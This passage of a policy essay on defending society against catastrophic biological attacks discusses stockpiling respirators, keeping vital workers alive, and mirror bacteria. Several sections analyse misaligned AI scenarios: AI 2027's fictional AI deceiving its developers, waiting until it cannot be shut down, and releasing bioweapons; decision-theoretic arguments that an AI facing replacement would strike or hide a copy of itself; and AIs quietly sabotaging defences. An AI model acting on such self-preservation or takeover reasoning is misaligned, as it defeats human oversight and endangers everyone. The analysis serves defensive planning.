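The best-known version of this story is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writer Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025). In one of its two endings, called "race", staff at a fictional American company find signs that their most advanced system, Agent-4, is working against them. An oversight committee votes six to four to keep using it because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. By the end of 2027 the successor could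 plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off.

In 2028 the AI still needs people for physical work. Workers who have lost their jobs to automation move to special economic zones for high pay, and the AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build its factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems agree to merge into one, called Consensus-1, under a treaty that people mistake for a diplomatic triumph. Consensus-1 waits again because it is more likely to succeed with more power.

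By 2030 the AI's factories have run out of room. In the middle of that year, the AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone and then triggers them. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and on submarines.

Disease plays a small part in this ending. By 2029 everyone in the story knows that the machines could overpower humanity if they turned on it, so the epidemic mostly saves the AI effort. People would still face the drones even if they stopped the epidemic or sheltered in refuges.

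Of the four protections, continuity of industry comes closest to what people would need here, but only if they keep control of that industry. The danger in this course is that factories and power stations come to run without human workers. Until then, people's labour gives them bargaining power, which they would have to use before the zones fill with robots, because masks and shelters cannot replace it afterwards.

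### Why an AI might strike at poor odds

If waiting is so effective, an AI needs a reason to attack early. Wiblin suggested that it might expect its developer to replace it with a newer model that did not share its goals. Greenblatt thinks the strongest reasons are fear of other AIs, fear that people will improve their safety measures or respond forcefully, and perhaps impatience. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a rational AI would attempt a takeover only if its overall incentives favoured it. Those incentives depend on the AI's alternatives as well as its chance of success.

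A hypothetical example shows how an AI's alternatives can affect whether it attacks. Suppose the AI values complete success at 100 and deletion at 0. If it has a 60 per cent chance of eventually succeeding by waiting, then waiting is worth 60, while an attack with a 10 per cent chance of success is worth only 10. If the AI then learns that its developer will replace it next month, and its chance of succeeding by waiting drops to 2 per cent, waiting is worth only 2. The attack is now the better choice, although it is no more likely to succeed than before.

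Strong biological defences could reverse that choice again by cutting the attack's chance of success to 1 per cent. They might not need to cut it that far, because the AI would have other options, such as hiding a copy of itself or persuading the company to delay the replacement. If hiding had a 5 per cent chance of leading to success, defences would only have to push the biological attack's chance below 5 per cent. The AI would then choose to hide rather than start a pandemic, though it would still be dangerous.

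Defences that improve slowly could also prompt an earlier attack. If a government announced that every household would have good masks in two years, an AI that had planned to wait might decide to strike before they arrived. Greenblatt sees some hope in a similar situation, where safety measures improve faster than AI's abilities. A misaligned system may then have to act early, and people may catch it and learn from the attempt. That hope is reasonable if the attempt is a failed escape from a data centre, but a pandemic would do terrible harm even if people learned from it. Buying the masks in secret would not help, because protection can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. The best the government can do is deliver the masks soon after announcing them.

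### Would the defences improve too?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the race ending makes the biological attack look much too easy. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he says, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, filters and germ-killing lamps.

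Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant notice of infection threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut spread 18-fold. He gives a range of 10- to 20-fold and says a reduction of that size would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

That holds only near the top of his range. A person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would bring this down to one or fewer, so outbreaks would shrink or at worst stop growing. After a tenfold cut, each patient would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, and outbreaks would grow. Coverage matters even more. If half of all infections happened in places without these measures, the overall reduction would be less than twofold, however good the equipment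 was elsewhere.

Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and that his biological arguments do not cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones. His main claim is that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position, like the AI in the example above that had good prospects if it waited. His argument is much weaker for an AI that expects to be deleted next month.

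He also says the defences will work only if physical security is run by local authorities that the leading AI does not control, the AI cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and it does not control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that the race ending violates these conditions. Nobody in it has learned how to make an AI loyal, so Buterin's protective devices would come from the misaligned systems themselves or from companies those systems were undermining. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point in the discussion there, arguing that the best AIs all belong to one coalition and could fail to invent any device that threatened its plan, or could produce a poor version.

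Tom Davidson, another participant, doubts that they could do this unnoticed. Employees could ask human experts for their 50 best defence ideas and compare them with the AI's list, and a conspicuous gap would be suspicious. Kokotajlo answers that the AI could fund plenty of impressive defence projects and neglect only those that would stop it, and people would never agree that the omissions proved anything. He concedes that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and insisted on better defences. He also expects real events to be messier than the scenario, perhaps a war instead of a single clean strike.

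Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how much it matters if a friendly AI lags behind a misaligned one. Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. Davidson thinks such a delay matters little when installing physical defences takes years anyway. More competitors might help, and AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores a version of the story with several rival systems. But Lukas Finnveden warns in the discussion of Buterin's essay that if all the systems were misaligned, they might join forces against humanity and divide the gains.

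Buterin's argument is more persuasive for the years before an AI controls government and industry, and Kokotajlo's for the years after. Defences are most likely to survive that change if people install them early and can check them for themselves. Anyone with a fairly simple instrument can test whether a mask filters particles, and an AI cannot alter the mask over the internet. A national network that looks for new pathogens is more useful against a silent epidemic, but it depends on software that an AI might have written or could hack. People also may not build a good defence just because it is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asks in the same discussion why nobody built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before those delusions became a problem.

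### When working industry helps the attacker

If a misaligned AI depends on human industry, defenders face a difficulty, because the power stations and chip factories that keep society running also keep the AI running. Protecting electricity workers would therefore protect the AI's electricity too.

Letting industry fail would nevertheless be a bad way to fight such an AI. Most people would lose water, food and medicine within weeks, while an AI with solar panels and spare parts might last for years. An AI with no supplies of its own would be hurt most, but people could defeat it by cutting the power to its computers if they knew where the computers were. Keeping industry running therefore helps the defenders more than the AI, as long as the defenders can still decide who gets electricity.

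Planners could prepare for that decision. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centres used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023. The share has been growing, but operators could in principle disconnect data centres and still supply homes and hospitals. It would be harder to keep hospitals, banks and delivery companies running, because many now depend on those data centres. They would need simpler systems that work without the data centres, and staff who had practised using those systems. An AI spread across thousands of ordinary computers would be much harder to cut off.

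In the third course, by contrast, keeping factories running through an emergency would on balance help the AI, because every factory that people build with its help brings it closer to no longer needing them. A defender would then have to distinguish plants that serve people from plants that mostly build more machines. This would be difficult even for an honest government, because the zones in *AI 2027* make consumer goods as well as robots.

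The premise that most needs testing is how long this dependence on humans will last, which became a subject of debate in 2026. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone for when it ends, an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they discuss the limits of today's humanoid robots and the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that workers cannot fully write down. Lack of such skill probably contributed to Aum's failure with bacteria, and a chip factory requires far more of it.

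An AI that depends on human hands might hire people. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagines a rogue AI paying people to wear gloves that sense touch and hand position. The AI could guide their work as they did it and collect data for training robots. This is speculation about a research prototype, but it shows how an AI could gradually become less dependent on human hands while its workers thought they had an ordinary job.

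These claims are untested, since nobody has run even a small power station or chip factory for years without people. If Lee is right, killing most of the workforce would remain close to suicide for an AI, and blackmail would be the biggest worry. If Cotra is right, AIs could stop needing people between 2031 and 2036, which would remove that protection. Some reusable respirators last 20 years in storage, so any that a government bought today would still work then.

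## Keeping vital workers alive and industry running

If death, illness, family duties and fear leave too few vital workers to run the waterworks, power stations and food deliveries, people who escaped the disease are in danger too. People die after about three days without water and three weeks to three months without food, so a long failure of these services could kill more people than the disease does.

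### How one failure leads to another

Patel and colleagues' RAND report on the fast, silent and saturating scenarios traces what the food supply depends on. Farmers need fertiliser to feed 340 million Americans. Fertiliser plants need electricity, power stations need fuel, fuel companies need pipelines and lorries, and transport needs telephones and police. If this chain broke, many parts of the United States would have too little food and water nearby for people to live off the land. Such failures also make the epidemic worse, because people without running water or electricity find it harder to wash their hands or stay at home, so more workers fall ill and more services fail.

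Past epidemics have caused smaller failures of this kind. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, rice yields fell by 12 per cent across Liberia and by up to 25 per cent in the worst-hit districts, and ALLFED attributes the loss largely to fear of infection. COVID-19 was far less deadly, but American meat processing fell by 40 per cent at its lowest point, and a third of US water utilities were short of staff. However, total US farm production fell by 2.6 per cent in 2020, and water utilities continued to supply water.

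These episodes show that illness and fear can cut essential output, but not how many workers can be absent before a modern economy collapses. The Federation of American Scientists cites a US government plan that projects that up to 40 per cent of workers would be absent in an extreme pandemic. No rich country has experienced absence on that scale in recent times.

### RAND's fast scenario

In the fast scenario, a new disease spreads through the air, partly from people who have no symptoms yet, and kills everyone it infects. Patel and colleagues are not confident that such a disease is biologically possible. They chose extreme values as a safety margin, so that defences that work in this scenario would also work against milder diseases.

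They are just as extreme in their optimism about the response. Health authorities recognise the threat after the first death, and the government acts immediately. Everyone except vital workers stays at home and has food delivered. Vital workers wear protective equipment on the job and miss work only if they are ill or dead, never because they are frightened or looking after someone. An effective vaccine is available to the whole population 130 days after the first death. The US government adopted roughly this goal in 2022, but for some diseases scientists have sought a vaccine for decades without success.

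Even with all this help, the workers fall ill too soon. Patel and colleagues assume that infections double every 3.43 days, the estimated rate in the Chinese province of Hubei after its lockdown in January 2020. They put the number of vital workers at 16 million. Growing from one infected worker to half of them takes about 23 doublings:

log₂(8,000,000) × 3.43 days ≈ 23 × 3.43 days ≈ 79 days

The vaccine would arrive at least seven weeks after that. The calculation starts with a single infection, as an accident might. An attack that infected a thousand workers at the outset would skip the first ten doublings, and half the workforce would be infected after about 45 days.

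### Masks and clean air at work

The proposed solution combines cleaner indoor air with elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. Many of these masks have a valve that lets the wearer's breath out unfiltered. Patel and colleagues want masks without the valve, because infected workers who still feel well would then be much less likely to infect their coworkers.

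In laboratory tests that simulated work, good masks of this type cut the particles reaching the wearer about 200-fold. Patel and colleagues assume that a mask without a valve would hold back the wearer's own particles equally well. This is plausible, but they have no measurement of it.

The report's target for air cleaning is 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour. One equivalent air change per hour means that a room receives as much clean air in an hour as it holds. The air can come from outdoors or through a filter, and germ-killing lamps count if they have the same effect. Because clean air mixes with the air already in the room, one change an hour removes only about 63 per cent of the germs in that time. Two changes remove about 86 per cent, and 2.5 remove about 92 per cent.

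A control room 10 metres long, 8 metres wide and 3 metres high holds 240 cubic metres of air, so 2.5 air changes an hour require 600 cubic metres of clean air an hour. A filter that researchers built from a household fan for about $70 delivers roughly 1,200 cubic metres an hour, enough for a room twice that size.

The target of 2.5 comes from a simple model of how many germs a worker breathes in. The number rises with the number of infected people in the room, the amount of virus or bacteria they breathe out, and the hours the worker spends there. It falls with the protection from the worker's mask (Pᵢ), the protection from the infected person's mask (Pₒ) and the rate of air cleaning (λ). For a heavily exposed worker, such as a hospital employee who spends 1,000 hours in rooms with one infected person for every 100 cubic metres, the model requires

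Pᵢ × Pₒ × λ ≥ 100,000 per hour

Two masks with a protection factor of 200 each give a combined factor of 200 × 200, or 40,000, so the room needs 100,000 ÷ 40,000, or 2.5, air changes an hour. If the infected person's mask had a valve that let out unfiltered breath, the room would need 500 air changes an hour, or one about every seven seconds.

The target limits a heavily exposed worker to an average of one infectious dose over the whole outbreak. If doses reach people at random, about 63 per cent of workers at that limit would still breathe in at least one, and in this scenario they would die. Most jobs involve much less exposure, so more than half of all vital workers could survive. But hospital staff and ambulance crews would need protection nearly ten times as good to bring their risk of death down to 10 per cent.

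Patel and colleagues recommend one mask for each of the 16 million workers. At $25 each, the masks would cost $400 million if the government bought them over several years. Buying them all within a year might double the price because manufacturers would have to expand quickly. About ten million portable air filters would add $500 million to $1 billion. These estimates exclude storage and replacement, and mask filters typically last only two to five years on the shelf.

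The report also proposes testing the plan in isolated military barracks. Some barracks would receive the full set of protections, and researchers would compare their rates of influenza and other common infections with those in unprotected barracks. If influenza still spread in the protected barracks, the plan would need reworking. Even if it did not, the plan might still fail against a disease as contagious as the one in the fast scenario.

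### Warning in time to put masks on

In the silent scenario, people spread the disease for months before anyone looks ill, so nobody knows there is a reason to wear a mask. HIV was similarly spreading by 1959, but doctors did not report an unusual cluster of cases until 1981. The disease in the scenario spreads much faster. Without restrictions, infections double every 1.6 days, and half the US population has the disease by day 44.

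Patel and colleagues want to detect a fatal disease before it has infected 1 per cent of the population. At that point, 3.4 million Americans could be carrying it, and it would reach half the country in only about nine more days. Their proposed warning system would read the genetic material in nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day and in waste from aircraft at ten large airports. They estimate that testing the swabs and testing the aircraft waste would each cost about $130 million a year. The swab estimate is uncertain because the report's detailed calculation requires 515 million genetic readings a day, while its summary gives only 16 million.

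In nine days, scientists would have to investigate an unfamiliar sequence and convince officials that it was dangerous without any sick patients as evidence. Officials would then have to tell most of the country to stay at home. The national stockpile can begin sending supplies within 12 hours of approving a state's request, but the state still has to deliver them to thousands of workplaces. Storing masks at workplaces in advance would save several of those days. Some workers' families would also be infected by then, so Patel and colleagues suggest that people might have to wear masks at home and sleep in separate rooms.

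### When healthy workers are not enough

Industry can stop even if workers are kept alive, because supplies can run out and a few specialists may be impossible to replace. ALLFED studied food, water, energy, telecommunications and protective equipment manufacturing, concentrating on the first three months of an extreme pandemic. It searched the literature and interviewed eight people with relevant experience, so its recommendations are an untested starting point for planners.

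Electricity supply can depend on a small group of control-room operators. They work close together, and one infection can send a whole shift into quarantine, so a company without a plan could run out of operators within weeks. Data centres had trouble keeping skilled operators and technicians even before COVID-19. Human error plays a part in more than 70 per cent of data-centre outages, and tired, overstretched staff make more mistakes.

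Suppose a control room needs two operators at all times, which is 336 hours of work a week. Ten operators can cover this by working about 34 hours each. If half of them are absent, the remaining five must each work about 67 hours a week. They might manage that for a few weeks, but probably not for 130 days.

RAND's scenario counts the defence as a success if fewer than half of vital workers are lost, a threshold Patel and colleagues call arbitrary. In The Latecomer's *Essential Workers Need Essential Protection*, Kevin Esvelt, who leads a biotechnology research group at MIT, and two colleagues suggest a better way to set it, by asking how likely each sector is to fail if 20, 50 or 70 per cent of its workers are absent for one, three or six months. The answer will differ between a highly automated power station and a meat plant that depends on manual labour.

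Several of ALLFED's proposals would help a service keep running with fewer people. Managers can divide staff into shifts that never meet, so that one infection does not spread to the whole staff. They can train each worker in another critical job and decide in advance which repairs can wait. When people fall ill at the peak of an epidemic, sharing their tasks among existing staff may be better than hiring replacements, because newcomers can bring the infection in. One study ALLFED cites found that sharing tasks this way could double the available labour. American water utilities also have a network for lending one another staff and equipment.

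Housing workers on site is a stronger measure. During COVID-19, some employees at water plants, electricity companies and factories that supplied mask makers lived at work for about a month at a time. In some places, a relief team quarantined at home before taking over. On-site housing protects a workplace even if it has too few good masks, provided the housing is good. Migrant farm workers in crowded, dirty accommodation had more infections and preventable deaths during the pandemic, so a badly run dormitory could be worse than letting people go home.

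Society can also reduce the amount of work it needs. In ALLFED's leanest version of the economy, restaurants and shops close and drivers deliver food to people's homes. Energy and telecommunications keep about half of their essential workers, and hospitals postpone all non-urgent care. This economy would need about 14 million vital workers, roughly a quarter of the 55 million American states classed as essential during COVID-19. It could not last indefinitely, because postponed repairs and medical treatment eventually become urgent.

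Supplies are harder to plan for than staff. A telephone exchange may have a generator but no priority contract for fuel. Most of the world's respirators come from China and the United States, so other countries could be unable to buy any. ALLFED mostly left out supplies from further up the chain, logistics, and fuel extraction and refining. It therefore identified many ways industry could stop but did not establish that the recommended measures would keep it running.

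ALLFED also wants plans in case industry fails anyway. Vehicles and generators could run on gas made from wood, as some did in the Second World War, and shortwave radio could replace part of the telephone network. Without industrial farming, yields of major crops would fall by an estimated 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, even without a labour shortage. Such substitutes could save many lives but could not keep vaccine factories running.

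### Who counts as vital

Specialists disagree widely about how many vital workers there are. Patel and colleagues started from a government advisory council's 2007 count of about 12 million workers in its most critical group and 17 million in all. They adjusted both figures for growth in the labour force and took the average.

The list of essential workers that the US government published during COVID-19 leads to much larger figures. In *Estimated N95 Respirator Needs for Nonhealthcare Essential Workers in the United States*, Fechter-Leggett, Fedan and colleagues matched the December 2020 version to employment statistics and found 85 million essential workers outside health care, including 15.6 million in sales, 10.4 million in education and more than half a million religious workers.

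| Source | Number of US workers | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 16 million | Average of two estimates from 2007, adjusted for growth |
| ALLFED | 27 million (range 14 to 48 million) | The minimum for society's basic functions, among people who probably cannot work from home |
| Federation of American Scientists | About 50 million | Essential workers in general |
| Fechter-Leggett and colleagues | 85 million, excluding health care | Occupations on the broad federal list of December 2020 |

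Esvelt and his colleagues argue that the government did not seriously set priorities, citing the clergy and school administrators on its list of essential workers. They would first identify the sectors that prevent collapse, and then the workers in those sectors who can provide a minimum service. Their criticism is fair if the list is meant for distributing scarce masks. But state governments also used such lists to decide which workplaces could stay open during lockdowns, and a broad list does less harm when used that way. For example, a teacher may be important enough to go to work during a mild pandemic without needing one of the first good masks in a lethal one.

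The difference between the lists matters because good respirators are scarce. ALLFED estimates that the United States could quickly find 7.1 million respirators suitable for an extreme pandemic (range 4.2 to 12 million). That is enough for 44 per cent of the workers in RAND's count but only 8 per cent of those on the broad federal list. The 27 million workers ALLFED counts as vital would need about 33 million respirators, partly because some would wear out or break.

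Only 1.5 million of the 7.1 million masks are in hospital, military and national stockpiles. Most of the rest belong to private companies whose employees use them against dust and fumes, so a government would have to find them and persuade or compel the owners to hand them over. Many would also fall short of RAND's standard. Patel and colleagues knew of no major model without an exhalation valve before 2020, so most of these masks probably release unfiltered breath. Adapters that filter exhaled air could solve this if someone stocked enough.

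Both groups give early priority to the people who make and deliver protective equipment, because their work can protect others. ALLFED estimates that about 270,000 respirators would cover these workers and the energy and telecommunications staff who support them. The national stockpile probably holds more than that, so even a badly prepared country could protect these workers first, then use the masks they make to protect other people.

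### Respirators in every vital workplace

The Federation of American Scientists proposes storing the masks where people would use them. Critical infrastructure employers that receive federal money for emergency preparedness would have to keep at least one reusable respirator for each critical worker. A workplace safety rule would extend this requirement to employers that don't receive the money. The federation also wants most of the national stockpile's mask budget to go to reusable models, and federally funded mask manufacturers to show that they could operate through an extreme pandemic.

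Reusable masks cost little to supply. Each one costs between $20 and $40 and can last for thousands of shifts, which works out at about $3 per worker per year, or $150 million a year for 50 million workers. The masks need about 1.5 per cent of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply of disposable ones, and a small company could keep its whole stock in a cardboard box. Employers could also use them during wildfires or bad influenza seasons, which would give staff some practice in wearing them.

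The proposal includes a weaker alternative for employers who do not want to store anything. They could pay a manufacturer for the right to buy masks at the start of a pandemic. In the fast scenario, the masks might arrive too late or not at all, so this option would suit a slow pandemic much better than a deliberate attack.

The federation addressed its proposal to the administration that took office in January 2025. Later that year, Patel and colleagues knew of no large programme to stockpile reusable respirators without valves. According to ALLFED, the national stockpile had bought 375,000 reusable masks in 2021 and distributed 96,000 of them in a trial. This evidence covers stocks up to 2025 and doesn't show what federal agencies have since decided about the proposed rules.

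### Will people come to work?

A good mask protects a worker at the factory but not their partner and children at home. RAND's scenario excludes this problem by assuming that nobody stays away from work out of fear. If 40 per cent of workers did, half the workforce would be missing once another 10 per cent fell ill. Esvelt and his colleagues expect that most essential workers would prefer to stay at home during a pandemic as deadly as the Black Death unless they had reliable protection.

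Workers have good reason to worry about infecting their families. If everyone else in the household is isolated, the person who goes to work is the one most likely to bring the disease home. Living at the workplace would prevent this, but workers would have to leave their families for weeks at a frightening time. ALLFED recommends generous pay, mental health support and protection against exploitation. These would help, but a parent of small children might still refuse.

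A stockpile of masks is of little use if workers stay at home. Protecting their families as well is an obvious remedy, but the cost estimates leave it out. The average American household has about 2.5 people, so 16 million workers and everyone they live with would need about 40 million masks. At $25 each, these would cost $1 billion instead of $400 million. Young children cannot wear masks made for adults, so some households would need an air filter or a separate room. Employers could also offer housing to whole families. These sums are small compared with the cost of a power cut that lasts for months.

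Workers may not trust an employer who says a new mask makes it safe to come in, especially if they have never worn one. Many also need the information in their own language. During COVID-19, Spanish speakers in the United States, who make up a large part of the agricultural workforce, received worse contact tracing.

### Is it fair to protect workers first?

A priority list gives some people protection that others want just as much. A young electrician would get a mask before an elderly person with lung disease, who may be more likely to die if infected. The usual defence is that the elderly person also needs electricity and food, and can stay at home if other people keep supplying both. This is convincing for people who can isolate, but much less so for those in care homes, prisons or crowded flats, who cannot avoid others even if every service works.

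The workers who get masks first are also the ones who have to go out while everyone else stays in. ALLFED reports that lower-income and minority groups make up much of the essential workforce. About a tenth of essential workers are undocumented migrants, as are 41 per cent of farm workers who grow crops. Many farm workers have no paid sick leave, so they lose wages if they isolate.

A scheme that gave food workers masks but no sick pay would do more to protect other people's food supply than to protect the workers. If the scheme required workers to register with the government, it might miss many who are undocumented.

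Politics can also distort a list. Every industry has an incentive to call itself vital, and an organised profession will make its case better than seasonal fruit pickers can. Officials could reduce the pressure by publishing the test they apply, such as whether people would lose water, food, heat or urgent medical care within a few weeks if nobody did the job. They would also have to apply it to individual jobs, since a water company's marketing staff would fail but the cleaner who keeps its control room safe might pass.

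Buying reusable masks before a pandemic would avoid much of the dispute over who counts as a vital worker, because a government could afford to include more people. A government that waits would have to choose between people when shops and warehouses are empty. One reusable mask for each of the 85 million workers on the broad list would cost about $2.1 billion at RAND's lower price. Fechter-Leggett and colleagues calculate that the same workers could need 17 billion N95s, the common disposable respirators, in a 40-week pandemic if each used five a week. At about a dollar each, those would cost about $17 billion.

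### Masks that leak

Half-masks work only if they seal against the face. According to the National Academies' *Frameworks for Protecting Workers and the Public from Inhalation Hazards* (2022), users can be sure of a respirator's full protection only if they have had a fit test and training. An earlier National Academies study, described in Infection Control Today's *Reusable Respirators are an Effective Option for Protecting Healthcare Personnel* (2018), judged reusable masks effective for hospital staff but found that hospitals would have to deal with problems of comfort, disinfection, maintenance and storage.

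Under RAND's formula, if poor fit reduced the mask's protection factor from 200 to 20 in both directions, the heavily exposed hospital worker would need 250 air changes an hour instead of 2.5. The 200 is an average from tests, so some wearers in a real emergency would get much less protection. American regulators credit this type of mask with a factor of only 10 because they want a figure that nearly all trained users will reach.

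Esvelt and his colleagues prefer powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a hood or mask. Air flows out through any gaps, so the wearer does not need a perfect seal, and breathing is easier. But the respirators cost $1,000 to $1,800 each, according to The Latecomer, and manufacturers sell only about two million a year worldwide. Supplying 16 million workers would cost at least $16 billion and take eight years of global production at that rate. Loose-fitting models also let the wearer's breath out unfiltered, so an infected wearer could endanger anyone with weaker protection.

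A mixture of respirators is probably best. Powered respirators would suit hospital staff with the highest exposure and people who cannot wear a tight mask, such as those who keep a beard for religious reasons. Most others could use half-masks. Some models fit most people at the first attempt, and Patel and colleagues propose buying enough equipment to test the fit of all 16 million workers within a week. Testing would be easier before an outbreak, when employees could also choose a model they can bear to wear for a whole shift.

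### Which attacks this protection would blunt

This protection is worth most against attackers who want to disable a society. A state that secretly spreads a disease to weaken a rival's economy gains little if the rival's power stations and ports keep working. The same is true of a misaligned AI that needs people to be too disorganised to resist it. A capable attacker might combine disease with cyberattacks or missiles, which masks do not stop. Healthy engineers would still make a large difference, because they could repair the damage.

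Protecting vital workers would also reduce a coercer's leverage somewhat. Suppose an epidemic would kill one million people directly and another five million through the failure of services. Protecting the workers who run those services could prevent most of these deaths, which would make it easier for the government to refuse the attacker's demand. But voters without masks might still press it to give in, so protecting only workers would help less against a threat than these invented numbers suggest.

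In a mass-casualty attack, the value of masks for vital workers depends on the weapon. Anthrax released over one city would put local ambulance crews and hospital staff at risk, but workers elsewhere could keep the country running without masks. A lethal contagious disease could empty workplaces everywhere. Masks for 16 million vital workers would then save many more than 16 million people, though others would still die of the disease if they had no protection and could not isolate.

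Keeping industry running would not make an attacker who wants everyone dead give up, but it would still help people survive, because industry could supply isolated households and make vaccines and more masks. This works only if workers can travel and breathe safely with a half-mask, which they could not do in the saturating scenario.

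## Extinction attempts and the case for refuges

An attacker who wants to cause human extinction has to kill even the people who hide. Eight billion people are spread over every continent and thousands of islands, and many would isolate themselves once they heard of a disease that killed nearly everyone. To kill them too, the attacker would need a disease that can enter isolated places without a human carrier, or would have to hunt for survivors after the first epidemic. A refuge that protects people from an ordinary epidemic may fail against either threat.

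### How deadly is deadly enough?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would have that goal. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, disease and deliberate overheating of the climate.

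Vermeer gives the central arithmetic in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would spare one person in 10,000:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million.

The total of 800,000 survivors is a little misleading, because they might be scattered at random. A city of a million people would have about 100 of them, and a town of 10,000 only one. They would have to find each other without telephones or fuel, so they could be worse off than 5,000 people on one island. But the calculation assumes that everybody catches the disease, and some communities would escape infection altogether.

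Vermeer's team concluded that a deliberate attack could probably kill nearly everyone it infected and could reach the whole world quickly. The team saw communities that would isolate themselves as the main obstacle to extinction. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but said "we cannot rule out the possibility". The team was more confident about nuclear weapons, finding no plausible way they could cause extinction.

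According to the study, an AI could succeed only if it had extinction as its objective, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, could persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and could keep running without human maintainers. The last condition is necessary because somebody or something has to deal with the survivors, which a sect that died of the disease it released could not do.

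The study adds that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Humanity could therefore die out long after an attack, even if enough people survived it to recover.

### An attacker in no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to humanity's survival, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that an AI would first take control, which requires far fewer deaths than extinction. It could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan", so it would not need to kill everyone in one attack. A commenter on the post goes further, saying that an AI in control would have billions of years to do this.

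The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 as a historical example. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country then surrendered. The example understates the force a takeover needs, because German troops had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days and held much of the country. But it shows that a conqueror does not have to kill most of a population to control it.

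Both sides can be right, because RAND estimated how hard it is to kill everyone with a particular weapon, while the Observatory considers what happens after people have lost the power to resist. The Observatory's argument depends on an AI being able to take and keep control, and the Rotterdam example cannot show that it could. If an AI did so, the 800,000 survivors in Vermeer's calculation would not guarantee humanity's future, and a refuge that could hold out for five years would only delay extinction.

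### A disease that does not need people

People in a refuge can wait out a disease that spreads only between people, because it runs out of people to infect. But an organism that multiplies in soil, water or dust without infecting anyone may become more common outdoors while people shelter, so waiting could make it more dangerous to leave. It may also kill crops and livestock, so a refuge would need a protected food supply as well as filtered air. Eventually, the people inside would need a medicine or some other way to live with the organism.

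The main example is mirror bacteria. The molecules of living things are "handed", like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a bacterium with all its molecules reversed might go unrecognised. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that it might evade the defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. It could then spread through the environment like an invasive species and threaten the food supply.

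Treatment would be difficult. Most antibiotics are handed too, so only a few existing ones could work. The WHO thinks scientists should be able to develop new drugs and vaccines for people, although making and distributing them quickly would be very hard. Protecting every vulnerable species would probably be impossible.

### How real is the threat?

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so all of this is inferred from ordinary biology. It might be less dangerous than feared. It would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. British government science advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but might also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. The US National Academies say that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat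 is missing and that opinions differ on how self-replicating mirror cells would fare in natural environments.

The worst case requires the bacterium both to thrive outdoors and to cause fatal infections. If it grew poorly in soil, it would be rare enough for people to avoid, and it would not be a catastrophe if it grew well but seldom harmed animals or plants. Researchers could not fully determine by experiment whether it would meet both conditions without making the organism.

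WHO says the capacity to create mirror life is probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. DeMarco, in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, gives a range of 10 to 30 years and a cost of about half a billion dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, which spent millions on its weapons, could not have afforded that, but a state could. Mirror life may be possible sooner than these forecasts if AI speeds up the research.

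Scientific opinion on mirror life has changed quickly. John Glass, a synthetic biologist quoted by DeMarco, recalls a 2018 workshop at which none of the 80 or 90 specialists thought making mirror cells was a bad idea. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless there was compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of these scientists had previously regarded mirror life as a long-term goal.

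Most of the proposals since then would restrict the research before anyone succeeds:

- According to United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board considers the risks of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high, but those of individual mirror molecules low.
- Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, with regulation of key technologies to follow after more discussion.
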